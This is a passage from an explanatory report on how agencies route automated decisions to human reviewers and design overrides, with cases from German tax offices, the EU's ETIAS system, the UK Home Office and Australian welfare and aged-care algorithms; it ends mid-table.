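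The agency can check calibration only if it finds out the truth about some of the claims it handled automatically. Even then, it is comparing the scores with its own records, so a perfectly calibrated score will reproduce any mistakes in them. Chow's rule and conformal prediction both use those records as the correct answers.

The model can also give a confident score to a kind of claim that was absent from its training data. If a delivery company starts paying its riders daily, and the training data contained no payroll records like theirs, the model will still produce a number, perhaps 0.05 or 0.95, because the arithmetic works on any input. The conformal guarantee does not apply to these claims, since they do not come from the same population as the 99. Software can check separately for unusual inputs, such as a claimant with 30 paydays in a month, but it may miss an unfamiliar combination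 of ordinary values.

An agency may also have too few reviewers. Suppose 300 of 1,000 claims fall between 0.25 and 0.90, and staff have time for 150. The agency should review the claims where the cheaper automatic choice has the highest expected cost. That cost is 280 for a claim with a *p* of 0.70 and 50 for one with a *p* of 0.95. In effect, the agency raises the price of a review until staff can handle the number of claims sent to them. At a price of 200, it would review only claims between 0.50 and 0.80. Sending staff the highest scores, as many fraud systems do, would waste part of their time on claims the agency would refuse anyway.

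Managers might prefer to give the same staff all 300 claims and tell them to work faster. If hurrying raised the cost of reviewers' errors from 40 to 150 per review, each review would cost 210 in total and be worthwhile only between about 0.53 and 0.79. The office would do more reviews, but some would do more harm than good.

### Triggers that need no probability

Agencies can also escalate cases based on facts that anyone can check, regardless of the model's confidence. Varga's agency could require a person to review every proposed refusal, so that an overconfident model could never refuse anyone on its own.

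The cost rule doesn't quite support this trigger. Its upper limit is 1 − *c* ÷ *R*, which stays below 1 however harmful a wrongful refusal is, so some claims will always look too hopeless to be worth a review. An agency might still adopt the trigger because it distrusts probabilities near 1, or because it thinks people should get a hearing before they lose money. But this would create a long queue containing only proposed refusals, and Reyes has already shown what can happen to those.

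Missing data is another useful trigger. If Varga's employer had not filed her October pay, poorly designed software might treat the blank as zero. A rule that sends cases with blanks to a person prevents that mistake. The agency could also send a case to a person when two records differ, such as a payroll file that lists 1,420 and a claim form that lists 1,100.

Sometimes the law contains a term that software can't apply. Arias, Moreno-Rebato and colleagues (2023) built a rule-based system for allocating secondary-school places in Madrid. Most of the criteria are fixed, such as whether a child has a sibling at the school or the family lives nearby. But the rules on proximity have an exception for *force majeure*, meaning abnormal and unforeseeable events, which nobody can list in advance. Schools can also award a few points for circumstances of their own choosing.

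The system checks the fixed criteria and then presents the lawful options, with reasons for each, to the body with the power to choose. If a flood closed the nearest school, the system could show who gets a place if the flood counts as *force majeure* and who gets one if it does not. Whoever encodes the rules must first spot the vague terms. A programmer who quietly defined "nearby" as two kilometres would remove the need for a person to decide, and the software would contain no sign that there had been a choice.

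### How Germany routes tax returns

Germany combines several of these triggers. The chapter *Artificial Intelligence and Taxation* describes a reform that took effect on 1 January 2017 and allowed tax offices to assess returns without human involvement. Section 155(4) of the Fiscal Code permits this unless there is reason for an official to handle the case personally.

The taxpayer can supply that cause. Every return that might lead to a fully automated assessment must have a free-text field where the taxpayer can enter anything they think an official should look at, and an entry there takes the return out of full automation. With a field like this on her claim form, Varga could have written that her October pay included September's overtime. The model did not have that fact, so no measure of its confidence could have shown that the fact mattered.

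Two other rules in the code make the free-text field more important. Data that employers and other bodies report count as the taxpayer's own statement unless the taxpayer enters something different. Tax offices should normally let people comment before deciding against them, but they can skip this step for automated decisions. For some taxpayers, the field may therefore be the only chance to be heard before the notice arrives.

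It won't help people who do not know what to write, or who do not realise that an employer's figure is wrong. It could also attract so many irrelevant remarks that officials stop reading them carefully. A tax office might then use a language model to pick out the important ones, so the trigger would depend on a model after all.

Section 88(5) covers the software that chooses which other returns need checking. Officials must examine the returns it selects and be able to pick out more themselves. The tax authorities must also examine enough randomly chosen returns and regularly test whether the system is meeting its aims.

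Random selection is the best way to find errors that the software misses. In the earlier benefit example, 40 of the 850 unflagged claims were wrong. If the agency investigated 200 of these at random, it would expect to find about nine wrong claims and could estimate that between 2 and 8 per cent of all the unflagged claims were wrong. It could also use these cases to check whether the model was calibrated at low scores. Random checks deter cheating too, because a taxpayer who has worked out what the software flags still can't be sure of avoiding review by an official.

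Random checks work only if officials examine the cases properly. Rechnungshof Rheinland-Pfalz's *Risikomanagement bei der Einkommensteuerveranlagung* (2020), a report by one German state's auditors, found that tax offices had examined randomly selected returns no more thoroughly than any others. Officials who do this will miss the errors they usually miss, and the software will look better than it is. ORH's *Risikomanagement bei der Einkommensteuer* (2025), a report by Bavaria's auditors, found that the state's risk system still had defects more than ten years after its introduction, and called for better data and faster work on checking the system itself.

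Meanwhile, the fully automated share of income tax cases in Baden-Württemberg rose from 12.6 per cent in 2022 to 15.9 per cent in 2024, according to the state finance ministry's *Leistungsbilanz 2024* (2025). It reached 18 per cent in 2025. A document published by the state parliament (Landtag) attributes the fully automated cases to the risk management system and says that AI does not handle any returns automatically there.

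Outsiders can't easily judge whether the other 82 per cent are the ones officials should see. The Fiscal Code forbids publishing details of the risk systems if this could jeopardise lawful and consistent taxation. Secrecy makes it harder to evade the checks, but it also prevents a taxpayer from arguing that the system uses a bad measure of risk.

### ETIAS, the EU's travel authorisation

The European Travel Information and Authorisation System (ETIAS) will screen visitors who can enter most of Europe without a visa, such as British and American tourists. Under the 2018 EU regulation that created it, software will compare each online application with police and border databases, a watchlist and a set of screening rules. If the software finds no match, it will issue the authorisation automatically.

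If the software matches an applicant to a record, staff at a central unit run by Frontex, the EU's border agency, will check whether the record really concerns the applicant. If the match is false, the application is approved automatically. Otherwise an official in one of the participating countries must decide, so the software can never refuse an application.

How much discretion the official has depends on the type of match. The screening rules look for combinations of characteristics, including age range, nationality, place of residence, education and occupation, that the authorities associate with a risk. An official may not refuse someone automatically because of such a match and must assess the person individually. But if the match is a confirmed alert that bars the applicant from entry, the official has to refuse. In that case, a person has checked the applicant's identity but not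 whether the alert was justified.

Nobody knows yet how well this will work, because ETIAS has not started. According to Which?'s *European visa waiver no longer confirmed for 2026, amid EES chaos*, the European Commission had planned to launch it in the last quarter of 2026 but postponed it without setting a new date. Corry (2026) reported in *ETIAS launch delayed again as border control warns of scam sites* that the application portal was still closed on 14 October.

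### Language models that defer

When a language model refers a case to a person, the note it writes for the reviewer may be useless. *Mechanical Enforcement for LLM Governance* (de la Chica Rodríguez and Martí-González, 2026) gives the example "further review is needed due to the complexity of the situation". A reviewer given this note has to start from nothing. An informative note for Varga's case might say that October's pay includes overtime from September, that the file does not show how much, and that her shift rota would settle it.

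The two researchers, from the bank Santander, tested one language model on invented banking cases, 300 for each set of test conditions. The model could approve a case, approve it with conditions, escalate it, defer it or decline it. They counted a deferral as empty if it didn't mention specific details of the case or didn't explain why these prevented a decision. When the model had only a written policy to follow, 27 per cent of its deferrals were empty.

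They then added controls outside the model, including fixed rules that decided some cases before or after it answered. For instance, the rules deferred any case with very little information and escalated any case with a warning about insider dealing. The share of empty deferrals fell to 7.4 per cent.

That improvement is weak evidence of how well the model itself writes deferrals, because the fixed rules produced deferrals from templates that automatically received full marks. About 41 per cent of the deferrals that the model still wrote itself were empty. The model with only a written policy also deferred so rarely that the difference in empty deferrals was not statistically significant under normal conditions. So if a fixed rule can identify a missing document, it should also write the request for that document.

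Good notes do not guarantee good decisions. When the researchers removed information from the cases, only 8.8 per cent of deferrals were empty under the added controls, but the share of correct decisions fell from 91 to 39 per cent.

Using a language model's confidence to choose cases is also risky. *Escaping the Agreement Trap* (O'Herlihy and Català, 2026), a study of content moderation at Reddit, found that a model's confidence in its final answer stayed between 0.95 and 0.99 even when the answer reversed. If a benefit agency treated such figures as probabilities, *p* would always be at most 0.05 or at least 0.95. With a review cost of 100, the cost rule would then never send a case to a person.

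O'Herlihy and Català instead propose a gate that allows automation only where the rules are clear enough. One model decides whether to remove or approve a post. A second model checks whether the rules support that decision and whether they could also support the opposite one. The gate permits automation in a Reddit community if the rules support at least 90 per cent of decisions and could also support the opposite decision in no more than 15 per cent of cases. All decisions in the other communities go to human moderators.

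The researchers tested the gate on 109,186 past decisions in 270 communities, but Reddit had not put it into use. It would have automated 78.6 per cent of the decisions. The rules did not support 5.66 per cent of decisions across all communities and 2.72 per cent in those that passed. The paper reports this as a 64.9 per cent reduction in risk, but the two rates give a reduction of 52 per cent. The reduction applies only to the automated decisions, and the researchers did not test whether moderators would do better on the rest.

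Clearer rules can reduce the number of cases that need a person. The researchers had the second model judge 37,286 decisions from one large community, AskReddit, using three versions of the same rules. When it saw only the rules' titles, 18.2 per cent of the decisions could have gone either way. Short descriptions reduced this to 8.8 per cent, and the full text, with exceptions and examples, reduced it to 7.4 per cent. A benefit office with a long review queue might therefore gain more from rewriting its manual than from buying a better model. However, O'Herlihy and Català warn against removing all vagueness, because moderators need some room to deal with unexpected situations.

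The gate relies heavily on the second model's judgement. That model's assessments correlated fairly well with those of 121 people (0.66), but the comparison covered only 30 cases. In another test, the safeguards missed 23 of 77 decisions with false or misleading justifications. The gate also assesses each community as a whole, so an unusual case in a community with clear rules would still be decided automatically.

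Even a perfect version of the gate would not test whether a rule measures the right thing. Varga's income test is so clear that software could apply it without asking a person, but the test leaves out rent.

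## How can an override be made usable without making decisions arbitrary?

Tom Reyes needs an easy way to change wrong results, or choosing the right hundred files for him achieves little. But if he can change any result he likes, Ines Varga's payment may depend on whether her file goes to him or to a colleague. An agency designing an override has to deal with both problems, and most of the available rules reduce one by making the other worse.

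### Who may override, and in which direction

The simplest rule lets whoever reads the file change the result. Reyes has the payslips open, so he can correct an error in a minute. He could also favour a friend, or be more generous to everyone than his colleagues are.

If only senior officers may override, a few people make all the exceptions and can keep them consistent. But the officer hasn't read the file, and Reyes has to decide whether the case is worth interrupting her for, so small errors will probably stand.

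In *Human Control and Discretion in AI-driven Decision-making in Government* (2021), Mitrou, Janssen and Loukis explain that German administrative procedure law lets an authority fully automate a decision only if there is a legal basis for doing so and the law leaves no discretion over how to interpret the conditions or what to decide. Under that rule, software alone could not suspend Varga's payment, because the statute in her case says that the agency "may" suspend it.

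Other rules apply in only one direction. In *The Computer Says So*, a comparison of immigration systems, Schwarzmann (2024) reports that Canada's immigration department bans tools that automate refusals. This protects applicants from refusals that nobody has considered, but it doesn't catch mistaken approvals. If software approves the easy applications immediately, officials may also start to treat the remaining ones as suspect, even when the software has found nothing against them.

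A one-way override has similar gaps. If Reyes could only change "suspend" to "pay", he could do nothing about a forged payslip in a claim that the software had marked "pay".

### Grounds, information and time

Kentucky's judges could reject a bail recommendation with a phrase like "flight risk", which gave outsiders little help in telling a good reason from a whim. A stricter approach is to list the permitted grounds. Reyes, for example, might have to choose between wrong data, a fact the software lacked, and hardship that the statute covers. But some cases may not fit the list, and officials may pick whichever ground produces the result they want, as some Polish job-centre clerks did. An "other" box with room for a sentence would help, and if officials used it often, the agency would know to revise the list.

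The European legal principle of proportionality offers a more general test. As Mitrou and colleagues describe it, a decision must be capable of achieving its aim, be the least intrusive way to achieve it, and not be excessive in relation to it. Suspending Varga's payment might protect public money, but it is not the least intrusive option if a phone call to her employer would explain her October pay. Reyes could write that reason in one line, and his colleagues could apply it to the next shift worker, so an override based on it would be much less arbitrary than one based on sympathy for Varga.

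An official can use a ground for an override only if they can see the facts behind it. Their screen should show why the software flagged the claim, which records are missing and how often similar flags turn out to be wrong. It should leave out everything else, because the official would not have time to search through it for what matters.

Summaries save time, but they can leave out the one fact that would justify an override. Open Rights Group's *AI in Asylum Decisions* makes this criticism of a UK Home Office tool, rolled out in April 2026, that uses the language model GPT-4o to summarise asylum interviews. The Home Office could help caseworkers spot invented facts by linking each sentence of a summary to the transcript. But an omitted fact would have no link, so caseworkers would still have to read the transcript to find it.

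An agency could lock the "confirm" button for two minutes on each file to stop officials from clicking through files unread. But officials could still wait without reading, and an official with four hundred files a day would need more than 13 hours to finish them. A maximum time per file keeps the queue moving but encourages officials to choose whichever answer is quickest to enter.

### Approval and reasons

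Supervisor approval is a direct check on favouritism and whim, but it also discourages corrections. If an official spots a wrong suspension at four o'clock and the supervisor is busy until morning, the official can confirm it and close the file that day. To correct it, the official has to wait and then defend the correction.

The agency could require a second official's approval for every suspension, whether the software or Reyes proposed it, and for no payments, instead of requiring approval whenever Reyes disagrees with the software. Reyes could then correct a wrong suspension without asking anyone. A dishonest official could also pay a friend without anyone else's approval, but checking one in twenty decisions at random afterwards would discourage this without delaying payments.

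Varga needs written reasons to challenge a decision, and a reviewing officer needs them to understand it. Mitrou and colleagues note that when an authority has discretion, its reasons must include the considerations it relied on in exercising that discretion. A few hundred recorded reasons can also reveal a pattern, such as the same payroll error in many files.

But officials may avoid disagreeing if only disagreement requires an explanation. Suppose accepting a recommendation takes one click and explaining a rejection takes three minutes. If Reyes rejects 40 of his 400 recommendations, he spends two hours of an eight-hour day writing explanations. His average time for everything else falls from 72 seconds a file to 54, and he can recover that time most easily by rejecting fewer recommendations.

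### The Home Office's IPIC tool

A Home Office tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) reportedly has this imbalance. It applies staff-written rules to immigration records and recommends which action a caseworker should consider next, in order of priority. The caseworker accepts or rejects each recommendation.

The campaign group Privacy International published *Automating the hostile environment* in October 2024, after a year of freedom of information requests. The analysis draws on internal documents about the tool. Officials have to explain why they reject one of the tool's recommendations, but not why they accept one. They also have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance.

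Privacy International argues that both features push officials towards accepting. The unequal explanation makes accepting easier, but the effect of the time limits is harder to predict. A cautious official might prefer to reject because they can still change their mind, but an official who accepts too quickly has less time to correct the mistake.

According to the ICO's *Freedom of Information Act 2000 (FOIA) Decision notice* (2024), the Home Office said that IPIC only makes recommendations, and that the department encourages staff to reject unsuitable ones and sets no targets for accepting or rejecting them. Staff who accept a recommendation must still enter the action in the main casework system before it takes effect. The department also said that IPIC helps choose which case to progress and does not recommend whether to grant an application or bail.

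This does not address the unequal explanations. The extra step after an acceptance may narrow the gap in effort, and the lack of targets removes one source of pressure, but officials with a backlog still have a reason to avoid writing explanations. The Home Office also checks a random sample of data from its rules every year, which could reveal a faulty rule but probably not an official who accepts everything.

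The regulator accepted the Home Office's description of IPIC, but it was deciding whether the department could keep parts of the documents secret, and it did not test how staff use the tool.

Schwarzmann, a lawyer who represents migrants, would replace the phrase "human in the loop" with "chain of decision-making", because people are involved at every stage. This is a useful way to think about IPIC. Even if a different official makes the final decision, IPIC can influence whose case reaches that official.

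Privacy International's *Complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* describes the group's August 2025 complaint to the ICO about IPIC and a tool for reviewing electronic monitoring. The group alleges that "design nudges" encourage officials to accept recommendations with little scrutiny, and that some decisions may be solely automated. As of May 2026, it had reported no outcome.

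In a statement Privacy International published about the complaint, representatives of some of the people affected said that officials sometimes accept IPIC's recommendations without giving reasons. An official may think hard about a case and write nothing, so this does not prove carelessness. But if the Home Office does not require reasons for acceptances, its records may not show which officials thought hard about their cases.

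### Reasons both ways, or a view before the score

The obvious remedy is to require the same explanation for accepting the default as for overriding it, but this is realistic only if the agency keeps the explanations short and sends Reyes fewer files. At his workload of 400 files a day, three-minute explanations would take 20 hours, so he would soon be pasting in a stock phrase. A shorter form might ask for one ground from the list and the document that supports it. If that took 15 seconds per file, he would still spend 100 minutes a day on it.

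Alternatively, the software could hide its score and recommendation until Reyes has recorded his own view. The agency would then learn how often the software changes his mind. Suppose his initial view matches the recommendation on 80 of 100 files. On the other 20, he switches to the software's answer 12 times and keeps his own 8 times. An ordinary log would show only that he overrode the software in 8 per cent of cases. With his initial views on record, the agency could also identify the 12 files on which he changed his mind and investigate whether he was right to.

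This design takes more time because he has to form a view on every file. If he is in a hurry, he can enter "pay" each time just to reach the next screen. He may also become attached to his first answer and dismiss a score that reflects a record he missed. And he can partly guess the hidden score, since a claim normally reaches him only if the software has flagged it. Mixing in some unflagged claims would make this harder.

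### Does better software make reviewers careless?

Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* tested whether people take less care when their software is more accurate. He hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 job applications each and decide whom to interview for a job that required mathematical ability. He built the applications from an international survey that had tested people's maths, so he could tell whether the recruiters' decisions were right. Recruiters earned their usual hourly rate and a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

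Dell'Acqua randomly assigned recruiters to work with no AI or with an AI that was right about 75 per cent of the time, about 85 per cent of the time, or always. Recruiters knew how accurate their AI was. They judged four applications alone and eight with its recommendations, and found out after each one whether they were right. The main test was the remaining 32 applications, which came without feedback. Recruiters had to click to open each section of an application, so Dell'Acqua could measure how much they looked at.

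Recruiters with the 85 per cent AI made less accurate decisions than those with the 75 per cent AI. On average, the group with the weaker AI spent more time on the applications, put in more effort and was less likely to follow the recommendation automatically. They also got better at working with their AI over time. Experienced recruiters accounted for most of these effects.

Dell'Acqua explains the result with a model in which checking takes effort but always finds the right answer. If a right answer is worth 1 to the reviewer and the effort of checking subtracts 0.2, checking is worth 0.8. Following an AI that is right 70 per cent of the time is worth 0.7 on average, so the reviewer checks, and every decision is right. Following a better AI that is right 90 per cent of the time is worth 0.9, so the reviewer stops checking, and one decision in ten is wrong.

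The model assumes that checking is very reliable. If reviewers who checked were right only 85 per cent of the time, the AI, which is right 90 per cent of the time, would make better decisions on its own. The experiment covered about an hour of freelance work with one clear aim, so it may not predict how a caseworker behaves after years of similar claims. Still, it gives agencies a reason to test their reviewers again after improving their software.

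Dell'Acqua concludes that the best joint performance by a person and an AI may require a less accurate AI, because it keeps the person alert. That would be hard to justify in a benefit office, where the extra errors would fall on claimants. An agency might get some of the same alertness by occasionally showing staff mistakes it already knows about, though he did not test this.

### Seeded cases

A *seeded case* is a test file with a known right answer that an agency mixes in with real work. Airports test baggage screeners similarly, using software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. The software fault in Allegheny County accidentally created a similar test, because researchers could later see which wrong scores the hotline workers had not followed.

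Varga's agency might give Reyes 20 seeded files with wrong recommendations and 20 with right ones over several months. If he rejects 14 of the wrong recommendations and 2 of the right ones, he is clearly telling them apart. The agency needs both numbers, because an official who rejected everything would catch every mistake. With only 20 wrong recommendations to judge by, though, his true rate of catching mistakes could plausibly be anywhere from 48 to 85 per cent.

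Results for a whole team are more reliable than results for one person, and often more useful. If most of the team misses files in which overtime appears a month late, the screen probably doesn't show the dates clearly.

Realistic seeds are hard to make. An agency usually knows about a wrong recommendation because somebody noticed it, so its seeds will tend to leave out the kinds of mistake that nobody notices. Reviewing seeds also takes time that real claimants need, and the software must keep seeded files out of the payment system. Staff should probably know that seeded files exist, but not which ones they are.

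The agency also has to decide what counts as a mistake. Suppose a seeded file describes the family with 1,510 in pay and 1,300 in rent. If the agency uses the income test to determine the right answer, it will mark Reyes down for noticing that the family can't meet its living costs.

### What override rates can reveal

An override rate is most useful as a warning that something has changed. If Reyes's team rejects 6 per cent of recommendations for a year and then 15 per cent in the week after a software update, someone should look at the update. The agency should also separate overrides that help claimants from those that hurt them, and compare the rates for different groups.

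Comparing individual officials needs more caution. An official who handles 200 files and has an underlying override rate of 6 per cent will make 12 overrides on average, but chance alone could easily produce any number from 5 to 19.

The Home Office is right not to set target override rates for IPIC, because they distort judgement in both directions. If Reyes must override at least 5 per cent of recommendations and only 3 of the next 100 are wrong, he has to reject two good ones even after finding all three mistakes. If he can override at most 5 per cent and a faulty data feed makes 12 of those 100 wrong, he has to leave at least seven mistakes in place.

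The agency can measure arbitrariness by sending the same files to two officials without showing either the other's decisions. If they reach different results on 15 of 50 files, claimants' payments depend heavily on which official decides, however well each explains the decision. The agency should also track how long officials spend on files, how often later reviews reverse their decisions, and what happens to claimants afterwards. The reversal rate should cover accepted recommendations as well as overrides, because otherwise officials who always follow the software will appear to make no mistakes.

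### One benefit decision, from alert to outcome

Varga's agency could combine these choices in a rule under which software may pay a claim but only people may suspend one. As in the earlier example, a wrongful payment costs 400, a wrongful refusal costs 1,000 and a review costs 100. A suspension that lasts the whole month counts as a refusal. Because the agency pays any claim that nobody reviews, a review is worthwhile whenever *p*, the probability that the claimant is ineligible, is above 0.25.

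1. **Alert.** The software gives Varga's claim a *p* of 0.34 and sends it to the review queue. Her payment continues. The software records the score, the version of the model and the main reason for the flag, which is irregular pay.
2. **First view.** Reyes opens the payslips and the claim form without seeing the score. He has about ten minutes. He suspects that October's pay includes earlier overtime, so he records "pay, but check the dates".
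3. **Score.** The screen now shows him that about 34 in 100 similar claims led to a recorded overpayment, and that irregular pay triggered the flag. It has no preselected answer.
4. **Contact.** He phones Varga, explains the question and gives her 14 days to send her shift rota. If she can't get it, he can ask her employer.
5. **Decision.** The rota confirms that she worked the overtime in September. Reyes chooses "pay", selects "fact the software lacked" and cites the rota. He would fill in the same fields to suspend her payment, but a second official would first have to reach that result independently, and Varga would have a chance to respond before the money stopped.
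6. **Record.** The agency keeps his first view, his final decision, the ground, the evidence and the time he took. A second official checks one in twenty closed files without seeing the original result. After three months, the agency adds any overpayment, review or rent arrears that it has learned about.

Reyes could handle about 40 files a day this way, a tenth of his present load, so the agency would have to hire more reviewers or flag fewer claims.

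### When the review queue is full

Suppose the team can review 80 claims a day and 90 arrive. Asking everyone to work faster would gradually bring back the 72-second review. Instead, at the end of each day, the agency could pay the ten claims with the lowest scores. If all ten had the same *p* as Varga's, the choices would compare as follows.

| What happens to the ten claims | Expected cost |
|---|---|
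| Officials review them | 1,000 |
| Software pays them without review | 1,360 |
| Software suspends them without review | 6,600 |

Managers might still be tempted to suspend payments until someone has time to review the cases, because their accounts would show the money saved but not the rent that eligible claimants could not pay.

Barring software from suspending payments also changes which claims officials should review first. They should start with the highest scores, because the agency will pay any claim that nobody reviews. An unreviewed claim with a *p* of 0.95 has an expected cost of 380. If the software could refuse claims on its own, the same claim would be a low priority. Reviewing the highest scores first means Reyes will see many claims that are wrong and may come to expect it, which is another reason to mix in unflagged files.

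The software should record the ten claims as "paid without review", so that nobody can later count them as human decisions. An official should check one of them at random the next day, in a slot the team keeps free, to estimate how often such payments are wrong. If the overflow lasts more than two weeks, the head of the benefit office should have to add reviewers or publish a higher threshold, because by then the agency is in effect already using a higher one.

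## What happened when Australia removed human discretion from two systems?

An override is useful only if officials have the power to use it. Two Australian federal systems left officials without that power. In a scheme that penalises unemployed people for missing appointments and other tasks, Parliament gave officials discretion, but the software did not allow for it. In home care for older people, the government's own rules removed the discretion.

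### "Must" became "may"

Unemployed Australians on income support have to complete tasks such as applying for jobs and attending appointments. Since 2018, the Targeted Compliance Framework has set penalties for people who repeatedly fail to do so. They can get demerit points for failures without a valid reason. Someone who collects enough points enters a "penalty zone" after checks on whether they are capable of the tasks. There, the first failure costs one week's payment and the second costs two. The third cancels the payment, and the person must wait four weeks and reapply.

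The payments are already small. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) reports that they usually range from $715 to $837 a fortnight and cites a poverty line of $978 for a single adult.

Until April 2022, the law required officials to cancel the payment if they found no reasonable excuse for the third failure. Parliament then changed "must" to "may", so officials also had to decide whether cancellation was the right response. According to the government's explanatory memorandum, they could now decide against a penalty that would have no practical effect or was otherwise inappropriate, as when someone misses a morning appointment but turns up later the same day.

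The software never prompted officials to consider that question. It cancelled the payment as soon as an official recorded that there was no reasonable excuse, and officials did not consider the person's wider circumstances on their own initiative either. The software had cancelled 964 people's payments by the time the head of the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations paused these cancellations on 4 July 2024. After the pause, it cancelled another 45 people's payments under a related provision, bringing the total to the 1,009 reported in Information Age's *Govt system cancelled 1,009 job seekers benefits*.

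The Ombudsman found the cancellations unlawful, but some of the 964 people would have lost their payments even if officials had considered the second question. Nobody can say how many, because officials never considered it.

### Why nobody noticed for two years

The employment department left its procedures and software unchanged because, it told the Ombudsman, the amendment was meant to reflect existing practice. Its policy staff assumed that its lawyers knew the software made the cancellations, while the lawyers assumed that the policy staff understood what the new wording required. The lawyers later said that they had never designed the wording to support automation.

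Services Australia, the agency that pays the benefits, came closest to catching the problem. In April 2021, a month before the government introduced the bill, it escalated its concern about the removal of "must" to the department, asking for more detail and describing a meeting as "critically important". After the meeting, the department restated its intention, writing that it did not expect any policy or process to change, and Services Australia raised no further concerns.

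Routine checks did not reveal the problem. The department tested whether the software followed its business rules, but that test couldn't show whether the rules still matched the law. Staff who checked the quality of decisions at Services Australia assumed that automatic cancellation was lawful.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman also criticised the department for taking too long to pause cancellations after identifying the problem. Both agencies accepted his seven recommendations, according to the Ombudsman's *Ombudsman uncovers adverse and systematic impacts of automation in TCF* (2025). One was to keep cancellations paused until the department had fixed its policies and systems. Another concerned a safeguard that the same 2022 law required, a "digital protections framework" covering matters such as natural justice, bias and privacy. The department had still not made one three years later. It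 consulted the public on a draft in September 2026, according to the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations.

The problems went beyond one word in the law. In June 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte finished reviewing the software and could not give any assurance about the integrity of the decisions it produced. On 26 October 2026 the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations resumed two other parts of the framework, including suspensions for refusing suitable work. Before suspending a payment for this reason, the private organisations that supervise job seekers must now declare that they are satisfied the person refused work. That requires someone to reach a view first, though the declaration itself may take only a click. Cancellations under the amended provision remain paused.

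### The aged-care trial

A royal commission recommended in February 2021 that Australia replace its separate aged-care assessments with a single process. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing developed the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT) to do this. An assessor works through a questionnaire with the older person, and an algorithm turns the answers into a level of funding. Assessors completed 22,002 assessments in a three-month trial that began in April 2023, and the department used the data to develop the algorithm.

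The department hired a consulting firm, Taylor Fry, to review the trial data. The review is among the internal papers in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Dot points on override* (2026), released under freedom of information law. The firm mainly considered whether the data were good enough to build a system that would run alongside funding assessments in 2024–25. It advised running such a system for a while before it affected anyone's funding. The review's scope did not include whether the system would work well enough to remove the human decision-maker.

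Taylor Fry also found that some parts of the questionnaire produced little data. Fewer than 3 per cent of participants, or about 660 people, completed the scales for incontinence and depression, probably because most people did not meet the criteria for using them. Assessors did very few tests of memory and thinking in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded them how important the tests were. The algorithm's developers therefore had less evidence about people with these problems.

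According to Taylor Fry, the department planned to test the model before using it, and the results would help determine how far a person kept the final say. But The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reports that a Senate inquiry heard the government had decided to remove the override in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget, which it delivered in May 2024. The department has since pointed to more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25 that informed changes to the algorithm. Those assessments may have improved the algorithm, but they came too late to inform the decision to remove the override.

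### The instruction of 31 October 2025

The new Aged Care Act took effect on 1 November 2025, and use of the IAT became mandatory. The day before, the department issued an updated manual that limited overrides. Assessors could still override the algorithm's result to recommend a place in a residential home or short-term care, such as end-of-life care, but they could not change someone's level of ongoing home support, for example from level 3 to level 4.

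The software kept its override function and still prompted assessors to give a reason for using it. The department planned to monitor overrides and to raise any outside the new limits with the assessors' employers.

Staff prepared answers to questions that assessors might ask. One question was how the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing knew the algorithm would reach the right result without assessors' clinical judgement. The department answered that the algorithm was built on data from over 22,000 assessments. These came from the trial, which Taylor Fry had not reviewed for that purpose.

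In *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway*, Liao reports evidence to the Senate that the algorithm was never trialled before its introduction. This is consistent with the trial, which tested the questions and collected data for the algorithm but did not test the final algorithm deciding people's funding without an override.

Lynda Henderson, a consultant who had worked on the tool's design, called the result a betrayal of what her working group had wanted, according to HelloCare (2026). Under earlier guidance, assessors would have been able to override the algorithm.

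### How answers become a funding level

The algorithm assesses a person's needs in three layers: what the person can do, how well their needs are already being met, and anything that makes their situation more complex than that of similar people. The department calls these complications "compounding factors".

Suppose George Tran is 79 and has a lung disease. He can dress himself but can't shower alone, which counts in the first layer. His wife helps him shower, so the second layer treats part of that need as met. Frequent falls might count as a compounding factor and raise his level.

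The first two layers are written rules, which the government has published in the Aged Care Rules 2025. The third uses regression equations (formulas with weights fitted to past data), which the Rules do not include. An official argued in an internal email that the algorithm was "not a black box model" because outside experts could examine it, but they could do so only if they had the equations. The department published information about the algorithm on 6 October 2026, but the Ombudsman said it was not yet clear whether experts could use that information to reproduce people's results.

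The algorithm also needed a measure of how much support people should get. Experts estimated this from people's assessment answers, according to Open Forum's *Australia's aged care algorithm comes under fire*. The default metric seems to be these estimates, rather than evidence of how people fared with different amounts of help. Open Forum adds that no studies have examined how well the assessments predict the services people use or what happens to them afterwards.

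It also warns that the tool draws on 11 clinical tests, each with its own errors, and that these errors compound when the algorithm combines them. That could happen, but errors in opposite directions can also cancel out, and assessors use only the tests a person needs. Without a study of the final results, nobody can tell which effect is larger.

### What an assessor may change

Officially, a person still makes the decision. Under section 65 of the Act, an official called an assessment delegate approves access to services, and under section 78 the delegate sets the funding level. But section 78 decisions must follow criteria, methods or procedures in the Rules. The department says the criteria in section 81-10 of the Rules allow only the ongoing level that the algorithm produces. A delegate who thinks Tran needs level 5 must still approve level 4 if the algorithm produces level 4.

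Assessors control the answers, and a delegate can ask for an error to be corrected within 42 days. An older person who disagrees with the funding level has 28 days to ask the department for a review.

In February 2026 the aged care minister, Sam Rae, told Parliament that the algorithm "does not replace assessor input" (HelloCare, *Aged Care Minister claims algorithm doesn't replace assessors*, 2026). This is literally true because the algorithm can't run without the assessor's answers, but critics were objecting that assessors could not change the result.

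The law also makes the aged-care tool harder to challenge than the welfare software. The Ombudsman could call the welfare cancellations unlawful because the statute used the word "may". If the department's reading of the Rules is right, the aged-care software does what the law requires, and Tran would need a change in the law to get a different result from the same answers.

### What the review figures can and can't show

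People requested 989 reviews of IAT decisions in the five months after 1 November 2025, according to *Aged care assessments from humans not AI*, a page by opposition politician David Batt. They made 170 requests in all of 2024–25, under the old assessment system. The monthly average rose from about 14 to about 198.

The increase shows that many more people objected, but not that the algorithm made 14 times as many mistakes. A new programme with new rules would probably have led to more objections anyway, and news coverage may have encouraged people to object. The number of decisions that people could challenge may also have changed.

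Liao reports that the department had finalised 606 of the 989 requests by early June 2026. It affirmed 92 decisions and varied or set aside 132. People withdrew 215 requests, and another 102 had no legal standing. These figures add up to 541, which leaves 65 finalised requests unexplained.

The 132 changed decisions can produce very different percentages, depending on the total they are compared with. The last row below assumes that assessors kept to the 2024–25 pace of about 200,000 assessments a year.

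| Compared with | Number | Share changed |
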